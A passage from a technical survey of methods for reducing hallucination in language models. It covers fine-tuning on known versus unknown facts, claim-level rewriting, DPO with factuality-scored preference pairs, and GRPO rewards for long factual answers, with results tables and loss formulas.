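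A second experiment used TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. A question counted as unfamiliar if the base model got it wrong in more than six of twelve attempts. A model trained on the true answers to all the training questions gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar training questions instead abstained more often as the test questions became less familiar. A third model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned to questions at random, and it abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

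Reward models have defaults of this kind too. When Kang and colleagues trained one on graded GPT-3.5 answers, it overrated claims about unfamiliar subjects, because GPT-3.5 had given correct facts that the reward model could not identify as such. They avoided this by training a second reward model on graded answers from its own base model, which mostly got unfamiliar subjects wrong. Reinforcement learning with the second reward model produced biographies in which 64% of the facts were true, compared with 53% for the first and 47% for supervised fine-tuning alone.

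### Guessing or forgetting

Newer evidence suggests that learned guessing is not the main reason models lose facts they already knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced this loss in newer models and then taught a small Qwen model up to a million invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million facts about the name-like places lowered the model's accuracy on facts it had known by 39 points, while training on the identifiers never lowered it by more than 4. If the harm came from training the model to answer without knowledge, both kinds should have done similar damage.

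They conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar names. The experiment only covers questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning, not questions it could never answer, so it doesn't refute Kang and colleagues.

If interference causes the loss, a developer may be able to keep the unknown facts and change the training instead. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on known facts for one pass and froze a copy. They then trained on all the facts, with a KL penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions. The drop in accuracy shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. They also tried updating only the attention layers, the parts of the network that pass information between tokens. That model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept the old ones. On 15,000 ordinary instruction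 examples, the two methods cut the drop in accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7 and 0.9, respectively.

### Probing and rewriting long answers

A sentence in a long answer often mixes facts the model knows with facts it doesn't, so the developer has to sort claims rather than whole examples. Wu and colleagues did this with a score called claim-conditioned probability, which estimates the model's uncertainty from the probabilities it gives to a claim's words. They removed the most uncertain quarter of claims and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on what was left. Adding training data made the model more accurate when the answers were trimmed this way, but less accurate when they were left as they were. However, a GPT-4o judge found the model's answers less helpful after training on the trimmed text.

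Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, published in August 2026, test the model's knowledge more directly. Their method, Recall Rewrite, starts from a human-written answer and works as follows:

1. GPT-5-mini splits the answer into claims and sets aside those that need no factual knowledge, such as opinions and inferences from the prompt.
2. It writes five questions about each remaining claim, and the base model answers each question twice.
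3. GPT-5-mini judges whether each of the ten answers implies the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
4. The claim counts as known if at least two questions drew an answer that implies it and at most two drew one that contradicts it.
5. GPT-5-mini rewrites the original answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with an abstention if too little is left.

One training answer correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. In all ten probes, the base model Qwen3-4B gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy. The rewriter deleted the sentence because the aim is to match the training text to what the model can recall.

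The probes also make mistakes. The claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596 failed because the questions asked for both the city and the year. The model gave the right year in nine of ten answers but named the wrong city in three. About a fifth of the deleted claims were not contradicted by any answer.

Becker and colleagues applied the method to 3,467 answers from Open Assistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations. About 79% of the claims that needed knowledge passed the test, and 302 answers became abstentions. They compared the resulting answers with the originals and three alternatives. FLAME uses the base model's own answers as targets. UNIT-cut is the trimming method of Wu and colleagues. Evidence Rewrite, also new, has the base model write an answer and keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports.

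They tested the models on 500 biographies and on WildHalu, which asks about 500 real-world subjects, many of them without a Wikipedia page:

| Training answers | Abstentions, biographies | Supported claims, biographies | Precision, biographies | Precision, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 76.6% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 73.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 81.2% |
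| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 80.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 84.2% |

Precision here excludes claims that the evidence neither confirmed nor refuted, so it is higher than precision under VeriScore would be. Becker and colleagues also report a "FActScore" of 76.4 for Recall Rewrite on biographies, but their version, unlike the original, counts every abstention as a fully supported answer.

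Recall Rewrite has the highest precision, but it halved the number of supported claims in the biographies, and much of its gain came from declining to answer. The model trained on the original answers averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims on the 248 people whom both models described, and the Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false. Precision on those people rose from about 49% to 56%. By this count, roughly 8 of the 20 points gained on biographies came from better answers and 12 from abstaining on difficult people.

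Most of these abstentions were sensible. In nine out of ten cases where only the Recall Rewrite model declined to describe a person, fewer than 40% of the other model's claims about that person were true. For example, the other model described the Danish archer Maja Jager as a Swedish singer. But the Recall Rewrite model also declined to describe the blood thinner Lovenox, about which the other model made 21 claims, all correct. It also refused to write a joke about a tax official, probably because the rewriter had turned some requests for jokes into abstentions in the training data.

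The results depend heavily on the number of abstentions in the training data. When Becker and colleagues cut that number from 302 to 100, the model abstained on only 66 biographies and its precision fell to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT-cut's. UNIT-cut also produced far more supported claims.

Another experiment shows that the other training answers matter too. It held the prompts and the 302 abstentions fixed and varied the share of known claims among those that needed knowledge:

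| Known claims in training | Abstentions, biographies | Precision, biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

Examples of abstaining thus had little effect when the other examples trained the model to state things it didn't know. This fits the TriviaQA result, where "I don't know" worked only when paired with the right questions. The experiment covers one model, and the answers with fewer known claims were also shorter, so length may explain part of the effect.

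Recall Rewrite did little harm to other abilities. The average score over four tests of coding, mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions was 68.9, compared with 69.8 after training on the original answers. It also raised biography precision on a second model, OLMo 3 7B, from 37.3% to 47.3%. OLMo's official version, which also went through preference training and reinforcement learning, reached 51.8%.

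### Teaching rare facts before fine-tuning

Filtering leaves gaps in a model's knowledge, which Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, try to fill by further pretraining the base model on facts it gets wrong. They argue that common facts crowd out rare ones. If Brand A's red shoes appear in the training text a thousand times more often than Brand B's blue ones, the model may learn to answer "red" for any brand. The correct answer can end up with almost no probability. When they asked the model what Yungay is the capital of, the correct answer, "Yungay Province", ranked 29th among its 50 candidate answers, with a probability of about $10^{-32}$.

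Their method looks for these crowding answers first. It uses beam search, which follows many probable continuations at once, to collect the model's answers, and then lists the 20 most frequent ones for each type of question. It pairs each correct answer with five wrong ones drawn at random from the list. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}},$$

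where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$ makes the correct answer more probable relative to the wrong one, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss on the correct answer, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The second term is necessary because DPO can widen the gap by pushing the wrong answer down without raising the right one. The results on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about little-known subjects, show that DPO alone lowered accuracy:

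| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 16.3% |
| DPO only | 9.7% | 13.1% |
| Next-token loss only | 30.0% | 38.5% |
| Both | 37.7% | 48.6% |

With a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 63.4%. The 4B model mostly kept its general abilities, although its score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 71.8 to 66.1.

These gains do not show that the models hallucinate less in general. Liu and colleagues appear to train and test on the same questions, since they repeat the whole PopQA set three times for training and describe no held-out set. If so, the results measure how well a model memorises facts it has just been taught, and the 4B model still missed 62% of them. The results also do not show whether the model guesses more on facts it was not taught, the danger Gekhman and colleagues identified. The method best suits a developer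 with a fixed list of facts the model must know.

### Dropping, rewriting or replacing an answer

The simplest choice is to drop every example that contains an unknown fact. This works for short questions but wastes data when answers are long. In the Open Assistant set, about two thirds of the answers had at least one unknown claim, so a developer would have to discard them and lose everything the model could learn from them about format and style.

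The median rewritten answer in Recall Rewrite kept 97% of the original's length, and the whole procedure cost $44 in API fees. However, the trained model gives less detail, including true detail. UNIT-cut seems the better compromise when coverage matters, since it raised precision on biographies by 9 points with almost no loss of supported claims.

Replacing the human answer with the base model's own text discards facts that the model knew but did not mention. It also adds the model's errors to the training data, which may be why FLAME did not help here. Checking the model's text before training on it removes many of these errors but leaves less to learn from.

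Replacing the answer with "I don't know" gives the model an alternative to guessing. When Gekhman and colleagues relabelled their Unknown questions this way, accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%. But it answered only 58.7% of all questions, so the share it got right overall fell from 43% to about 36%, while the share it got wrong fell from 57% to 22%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is for the user than no answer.

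A developer can also leave the answer unchanged and append a list of its uncertain claims, as Wu and colleagues propose. Their models stayed as helpful as before, but the lists separated false claims from true ones only slightly better than chance.

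## Building preference pairs from factuality scores and training on them

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model answers to imitate but no examples of what to avoid. A *preference pair* gives it both, because it contains two answers to one prompt and marks one of them as better. A developer who can score answers automatically can make thousands of these pairs from a model's own output, without human labels:

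1. Sample several answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Score each answer, for example by its factual precision.
3. Pair up answers to the same prompt, mark the higher-scoring one as preferred, and drop ties.
4. Train the model on the pairs with *direct preference optimization* (DPO).

The scores are used only during training, so the trained model answers without search or a verifier. Each pair records only which answer scored higher, so a pair with precisions of 0.81 and 0.80 counts as much as one with 0.90 and 0.20.

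### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the optimum of the reinforcement learning objective in the first section, $\pi^*(y|x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Any policy therefore implies a reward, which a developer can read off from its probabilities.

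The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. It assumes that the preferred answer $y_w$ beats the rejected answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The constant $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. The loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded preferences. With $\rho(y)$ for the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, it is

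$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more probable the answer $y$ has become since training began. The difference between the two log-ratios, multiplied by $\beta$, is the margin by which the policy favours the preferred answer. The function $\sigma$ turns the margin into a probability, and the expectation averages over the set of pairs $\mathcal{D}$. With a smaller $\beta$, the policy has to move further from the reference model to reach the same margin.

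At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training then doubles the policy's probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The margin rises to about 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. A pair influences the weights less as its margin grows.

DPO needs no separate reward model and no fresh samples during training, which makes it much simpler than older reinforcement learning methods. But its loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so the loss can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less probable. Liu and colleagues countered this by adding a next-token loss. The pairs also come from the model as it was before training, so they become less representative of its outputs as it changes.

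### The first test on biographies and medical questions

Tian and colleagues introduced this recipe for long factual answers in 2023. They chose 355 well-known people and 200 common medical conditions, and held back 59 of the people and 50 of the conditions for testing. They used Llama 1 7B to generate ten short biographies of each person and six answers to each of six questions about each condition, such as "What are the common symptoms of a stroke?"

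Ten answers to the same prompt make 45 pairs, so the 296 training biographies gave at most 13,320 pairs before ties were removed. The medical questions gave at most 13,500. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on all the sampled answers, good and bad, and then applied DPO. The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect facts per answer for Llama 2 7B. "Chat" is Meta's assistant version of the model, trained on human preferences.

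| Llama 2 7B | Biographies: correct / incorrect | Precision | Medical: correct / incorrect | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 19.0 / 6.4 | 0.748 | 9.6 / 5.5 | 0.636 |
| SFT only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 0.701 | 11.8 / 6.8 | 0.635 |
| DPO, FActScore pairs | 17.1 / 2.0 | 0.895 | 12.5 / 3.5 | 0.783 |
| DPO, confidence pairs | 11.3 / 2.1 | 0.846 | 11.4 / 4.8 | 0.704 |

The model trained on FActScore pairs had a 58% lower error rate than the chat model on biographies (10.5%, down from 25.2%) and a 40% lower rate on medical questions. Its biographies had about two fewer correct facts each than the chat model's, and over four fewer incorrect ones. On both tasks, it gave more correct facts and fewer incorrect ones than the SFT model it started from.

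The comparison with the chat model favors the method, because the chat model has to handle every kind of request and the trained model only had to handle one. Tian and colleagues also applied DPO to the chat model. This raised precision from 0.636 to 0.682 on medical questions and from 0.748 to 0.831 on biographies, where the error rate fell by about a third.

The confidence pairs, which rely on how consistent the model's own answers are, removed about as many errors from Llama 2's biographies as the FActScore pairs did, but they did not add correct facts. They barely helped Llama 1 with medical questions, where precision rose from 0.630 to 0.642 and the number of incorrect facts also rose slightly.

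FActScore was used both to choose the training pairs and to measure the result, so the model might have learned to raise its FActScore without becoming more accurate. The human check described in the section on scoring makes this unlikely, because people who compared Llama 1's answers with Wikipedia also found far fewer errors after training.

The training also made the model's sentences simpler and more direct, and some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order. GPT-4 judged the trained model less conversational than the SFT model on 77.5% of 40 questions for Llama 1 and 65.6% of 32 questions for Llama 2. This change in style was unintended and probably occurred because plain statements are easier to confirm.

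### Fitting factuality into the training of an assistant

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied how to keep an assistant factual while training it to follow instructions of all kinds. They began with a pilot study on biographies, in which they varied the source of the training answers. Llama 2 7B wrote some of the answers on its own and others with retrieved documents to read.

| Llama 2 7B | Precision | Correct / incorrect facts |
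|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.1% | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Untrained, with retrieved documents | 55.4% | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 37.9% | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| SFT on answers written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO on its own answers, ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO preferring answers written with documents | 23.5% | 12.7 / 34.9 |

Training on the answers written with documents gave the least accurate models, even though those answers were the most accurate. The problem was much worse with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues favour the explanation from the previous section, that the documents contained facts the model could not recall, so the model learned to write as if it knew them. DPO may also have done worse because the preferred and rejected answers came from different prompts and probably differed in style as well as accuracy.

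The next experiments trained a full assistant from Llama 2 70B. With five example biographies in its prompt, the base model wrote biographies with 53.1% factual precision. Standard supervised fine-tuning on 3,200 human-written answers lowered this to 44.7%, and standard DPO on answers ranked by how well they followed instructions lowered it further to 42.3%. The ranking favoured long, detailed answers, and each biography gained on average 3.5 correct facts and 8.2 incorrect ones.

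FLAME changes both training stages. In each, the model first decides whether an instruction calls for facts, as "Please give me a brief history of coffee" does and "Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon" doesn't. In the supervised stage, FLAME keeps the human answers for instructions that don't call for facts. For the others, the base model writes ten answers, guided by five similar examples, and these become the training targets.

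In the preference stage, Lin and colleagues build a pair of answers ranked by instruction-following for every instruction. For fact-seeking instructions, they add a second pair with the highest and lowest factual precision. They discard this second pair if the answers' instruction-following scores differ by more than half a point on a 1-to-5 scale, so that training doesn't reward accurate but unhelpful answers. They then train on both sets of pairs together using DPO.

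| Llama 2 70B | Win rate | Biography precision | Correct / incorrect facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 27.1% | 44.7% | 21.1 / 26.8 |
| Standard SFT and DPO | 50% (baseline) | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 |
| Standard SFT, DPO on factuality pairs only | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 / 23.9 |
| FLAME, both stages | 51.2% | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 |

The win rate is the share of 805 general instructions on which a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answer to the baseline's. Training on factuality pairs alone made the assistant more accurate but less helpful. FLAME kept the baseline's helpfulness and raised precision by 5.6 points, with more correct facts and fewer incorrect ones. When Amatya and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026, they reproduced the gain in factuality but not the finding that helpfulness doesn't drop.

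FLAME recovered only part of the lost precision, remaining about five points below the base model. It is also unclear whether separate rankings help. When Lin and colleagues merged the two scores into one and paired the best answer with the worst, precision was 45.1% and the win rate was 50.1%. Separate pairs from the same starting model gave 44.9% and 51.7%. With 805 instructions, the 1.6-point difference in win rate could easily be chance.

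Identifying which instructions need facts seems to matter more. Building factuality pairs for every instruction raised precision slightly, from 45.0% to 46.8%, but cut the win rate from 51.7% to 46.8%. Going further and scoring only the sentences that state facts lowered precision to 42.9%, probably because the model was bad at picking out those sentences.

### Shorter answers and length-matched pairs

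Because precision is biased towards short answers, the preferred answers in pairs ranked by precision will usually be the shorter ones. Chen and colleagues point out that leaving out false statements makes an answer shorter as well as more factual. DPO can then lower its loss by making all short answers more probable, whatever they state, and the trained model may write much less.

Their remedy is to pair only answers of similar length. They sample ten answers to each prompt, consider every possible pair, and keep the one with the largest gap in precision that satisfies two conditions:

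$$P_c-P_r>0.1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\left|1-\frac{l_c}{l_r}\right|\le 0.1.$$

Here $P_c$ and $P_r$ are the precisions of the chosen and rejected answers, and $l_c$ and $l_r$ are their lengths. A rejected answer of 300 words can be paired only with a chosen answer of 270 to 330 words. Prompts without a suitable pair drop out, but about 4,000 prompts still yielded 3,700 pairs.

Answers do not always get shorter without this rule. The Llama 2 model that Tian and colleagues trained stated 19 facts per biography, against 17 for the SFT model. In FLAME, training on factuality pairs alone shortened biographies by about 5%, while standard DPO lengthened them by 22%. How much answers shrink probably depends on how strongly length correlates with precision in the preference pairs, which a developer can measure before training.

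Length is one of several features a model can learn in place of accuracy. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) examines models that learned new facts through further pretraining and then went through DPO. In one dataset, the rejected answer was longer in at least 98% of pairs, and rejected answers were on average 2.2 to 3.5 times as long as the chosen ones. Many rejected answers were also factually correct, so the model could learn only style from those pairs.

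Plain DPO made all three models in this comparison worse. The score fell by 0.359 for a Qwen3 model, where 13% of the rejected answers were wrong, but by 0.011 for a Gemma 4 model, where 73% were. The proposed remedy keeps the pairs in which both answers are correct but swaps their "chosen" and "rejected" labels, so that these pairs train the model away from the preferred style. If $p$ is the share of pairs with a wrong rejected answer, each swapped pair gets a weight of $p/(1-p)$, which makes the two effects on style cancel. The remedy beat both plain DPO and no DPO on all three models.

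### Learning from single sentences

Even a well-matched pair mixes true and false statements in both responses. If the preferred biography has the right birthplace and a wrong date, DPO makes both more probable. It also makes the true sentences in the rejected biography less probable. To avoid this, *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves false sentences in the preferred response and true sentences in the rejected one out of the loss.

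The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its sentences, each given the ones before it, so the log-ratio for a whole answer is a sum over sentences $s_i$. Mask-DPO keeps only some of the terms:

$$M_w=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct in }y_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i|x,s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i|x,s_{<i})},\qquad M_l=\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{incorrect in }y_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_j|x,s_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_j|x,s_{<j})},$$

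$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta M_w-\beta M_l)\big].$$

A separate model, ANAH-v2, labels each sentence as hallucinated or not. The answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences become the preferred and rejected answers. The model being trained learns from the correct sentences in the preferred answer and the incorrect ones in the rejected answer, and uses the other sentences only as context.

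Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 8,046 questions and tested it on 177 others about different topics. They measured the results with ANAH-v2 and, because that model had also labelled the training data, with FActScore:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct sentences (ANAH-v2) | Precision (FActScore) | Correct / incorrect facts (FActScore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.2% | 19.4% | 5.95 / 21.29 |
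| Plain DPO | 68.4% | 23.4% | 5.71 / 18.98 |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% | 5.90 / 18.59 |

Masking helped by both measures, but the gain over the untrained model was 28 points when scored by ANAH-v2, which supplied the training labels, and only 6 points when scored by FActScore. By FActScore's count, an answer lost fewer than three of its 21 incorrect facts and gained no correct ones. Some of the larger gain may therefore reflect ANAH-v2's biases, although FActScore may also understate the improvement because it checks each answer against limited evidence.

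This study's results also support FLAME's warning that training on better-informed answers can make a model less accurate. When the preferred answers came from Llama with a reference document in its prompt, only 39.4% of the trained model's sentences were correct, ten points lower than with no training. Using answers from another model, InternLM2, raised the figure to 59.4%, compared with 77.5% for Llama's own answers.

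*FactAlign* trains on both whole answers and single sentences with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that doesn't need pairs. KTO takes individual texts labeled good or bad and makes the good ones more probable and the bad ones less probable, relative to the reference model. This suits sentences, which have no natural counterpart in another answer. A whole answer is labeled good if its F1@100 is above 0.75, and a sentence is labeled good only if all its claims have support. The total loss is the answer-level loss plus twice the sentence-level loss.

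Because F1@100 gives full marks for completeness only at 100 supported claims, this training lengthens answers. The last column estimates the unsupported claims per answer from the other two:

| Model | Claims per answer | Precision | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 67 → 135 | 77.4% → 79.6% | 15 → 28 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 82 → 107 | 74.4% → 78.3% | 21 → 23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 122 → 133 | 71.9% → 78.5% | 34 → 29 |

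F1@100 rose for all three models, by 25 points for Gemma, but Gemma's answers also contained almost twice as many unsupported claims as before. Only Llama 3 made fewer errors in total. Labelling preference pairs by precision thus favours shorter answers, while labelling them by F1 at a high $K$ favours longer ones. A developer can strike a balance by varying the share of training data labelled by each criterion.

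Removing the sentence-level labels lowered Gemma's precision from 78.4% to 73.3% after one round of training. Training for three rounds, with fresh answers from the updated model each time, helped even more, raising F1@100 from 77.1 to 86.5. The method also needs ordinary preference data alongside the factuality data. Without it, the model often repeated itself and its score fell to about its starting level. Amatya and colleagues confirmed a gain for the released model, but not for one they retrained without the ordinary data.

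### Whether the gains carry over to other questions

In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two Llama models on about 2,700 biography pairs each, then tested them on three other kinds of question. The first kind had false premises, such as "Why was Albert Einstein awarded the 1922 The Nobel Prize in Physics?" (Einstein won the 1921 prize). The second asked for short facts, and the third asked for long answers on open-ended topics. The table gives factual precision for the long answers and accuracy for the other two kinds.

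| Llama 3 8B | Biographies | Open-ended | False premises | Short facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 86.4% | 69.1% | 82.9% | 74.3% | 78.2% |
| DPO on biography pairs | 91.9% | 72.3% | 56.0% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| DPO with atomic preferences added | 90.7% | 69.5% | 67.3% | 77.3% | 76.2% |

Training on biographies improved the model's biographies and, slightly, its other long answers, but made it far worse at noticing false premises. A likely reason is that biography prompts never contain false premises, so every training example rewards going along with the request. This decline did not happen to every model. Llama 2, which started with a much lower score on false premises, improved from 23.0% to 36.2%.

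Yuan and colleagues blame *under-alignment*, meaning that training hardly changed the model's behaviour outside biographies. They fed the trained model's text back to the original model and counted the tokens that the original had ranked lower. These tokens were almost three times as common in biographies as in answers on open-ended topics. However, they measured this only in Llama 2 and only on long answers. Under-alignment can't explain why Llama 3 lost 27 points on false premises, because its behaviour there must have changed a great deal.

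To fix this, they add *atomic preferences*, pairs that each concern one fact. ChatGPT splits the biographies into claims, and the model judges several times whether each claim is true or false. If it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, the claim becomes a new training prompt, with a right verdict as the preferred answer and a wrong one as the rejected answer. Claims on which the model is always right or always wrong are discarded. This resembles Gekhman and colleagues' finding that half-known facts are the best material for fine-tuning.

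The 2,063 extra pairs raised the average score for almost every training method that Yuan and colleagues tried. Even with them, Llama 3 trained with DPO scored below the untrained model. Llama 3 did best with CPO, an approximation of DPO that needs less compute, averaging 81.9% once the atomic preferences were added. The extra pairs slightly lowered Llama 3's precision on long answers, so they mainly helped with short questions and false premises.

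As Llama 2 was trained on more biography pairs, its accuracy on short facts fell sharply and its precision on long answers soon levelled off. On other kinds of question, pairs whose two answers differed in precision by 0.1 to 0.2 worked better than pairs with larger gaps.

Training on a broader range of subjects seems to help. Gu and colleagues compared two training sets of equal size, one with three questions on each of 894 topics and the other with one question on each of 2,682. The broader set gave 69.0% correct sentences and the narrower one 65.0%. When both sets were twice as large, the gap was 1.5 points. Training topics also helped more when they were close to the test topics in the model's internal representation, by 4.5 points for Llama. *FactAlign* shows the same pattern. With half the topics left out of training, F1@100 was 76.5 on the included topics and 72.2 on the others, compared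 with about 68 to 69 for training on ordinary preferences alone.

Mask-DPO's gain also carried over to biographies, which its training set did not include. Precision rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, close to the 40.5% of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Correct facts per biography fell from 17 to 12, and incorrect ones from 32 to 15. Tian and colleagues' method, applied to the same model and training questions, reached 38.0% precision with 16 correct facts, so masking raised precision by about a point but removed nearly four correct facts per biography.

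Gu and colleagues believe that the training changes the model's knowledge as well as what it writes. As evidence, they sampled up to 256 answers to each question from the trained and untrained models and kept each model's most factual one. The trained model scored 94.1% and the untrained model 81.0%. They argue that if training had only made good answers more frequent, the untrained model should have caught up with that many samples. The result is consistent with their view but doesn't establish it, because a model can reach a high percentage more easily by making fewer claims, and 256 samples may be too few to find an answer that the untrained model rarely gives.

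### Pairs from several imperfect metrics

All these methods inherit the errors of whatever scores the answers. One way to reduce the effect of these errors is to keep a pair only when several metrics agree on which answer is better. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) tested this on summaries in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*. They targeted statements that are unfaithful to a document rather than false statements about the world, but the method of building pairs would apply to either.

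The researchers had the model write two nearly identical summaries of each document, for example by taking its two most probable outputs. They then scored both summaries with two metrics that take little compute. One measures how similar a summary is to the document in meaning, and the other estimates whether the document implies the summary. They discarded the 27% to 37% of pairs on which the metrics disagreed and trained with DPO on the rest.

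AlignScore, a stronger metric that was not used to choose the pairs, rose for all four models on both datasets. On news articles, the score of BART, a small, older summarisation model, rose from 61.9 to 86.6. Newer models had less room to improve. Llama 3.2 3B went from 86.1 to 88.7, and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from 82.5 to 83.2.

Pairing near-identical summaries worked much better than pairing very different ones. When one summary in each pair came from random sampling instead, BART reached only 72.0. If two summaries differ in only a few words, the model has little to learn from except the difference in accuracy. Matching answers by length addresses the same problem. Discarding disagreements helped less consistently, raising AlignScore in 11 of 16 combinations of model, dataset and pairing method and lowering it in the other five.

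Training also lowered the overall quality of the summaries. When ChatGPT compared them with the original models' summaries, it preferred the new ones less than half the time in seven of eight cases, with win rates as low as 39%. Its explanations favoured summaries with more detail, which the trained models had left out to avoid mistakes.

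## Reinforcement learning with a factuality reward for long answers

A fixed set of preference pairs doesn't cover new mistakes the model makes as it changes. In *online* training, the model writes new answers at each step, a program scores them, and the training algorithm updates the model before it writes the next batch. FactAlign was partly online because it collected new answers between its three rounds of training, and this helped.

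Online training can also use the size of a score, which preference pairs discard. However, it gives the model many more chances to find answers that score well without being better, so much of the research is about what the reward should measure.

### Group relative policy optimization

The usual algorithm is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, often four or eight, and a reward function gives them scores $R_1,\dots,R_G$. The *advantage* of answer $i$ is its score relative to the rest of the group:

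$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Suppose two of eight answers earn 1 and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the two good answers get an advantage of +1.73 each and the six bad ones −0.58 each. GRPO then makes every token of the good answers more probable and every token of the bad ones less probable, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

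Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $w_{i,t}$ is the probability of its token $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer. The clip function keeps this ratio within a narrow range. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% on one batch does not increase the objective further. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.

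An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory.

GRPO uses only the differences in reward between answers in the same group. If a group consists of eight biographies of an obscure person and all of them fail an all-or-nothing test, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. When each answer has a 1% chance of passing, all eight fail in 92% of groups. GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a correct birthplace in a poor biography becomes less probable along with the errors.

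### A graded reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, the Meta team that compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts, used GRPO to train a model that reasons before it gives a long factual answer. A response in the wrong format earns −1. Any other response $y$ to a question $x$ earns

$$R(y|x)=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbf{1}[y_{\text{ans}}\succ y_{\text{ref}}],$$

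where a faster version of VeriScore finds $T$ claims in the answer, $F$ of them supported. The first term is nearly the same as factual precision. The second grows with the number of supported claims, but more and more slowly. The third adds $\mu$ if a language model judges the answer better than one from the model as it was before training.

With $\lambda=0.01$ and $\mu=0.1$, an answer that has 20 supported claims out of 25 and wins its comparison earns 0.77 for precision, 0.03 for detail and 0.10 for relevance, or 0.90 in total. Doubling the number of supported claims would add only about 0.007 through the detail term, while winning the comparison adds as much as a 10-percentage-point increase in precision.

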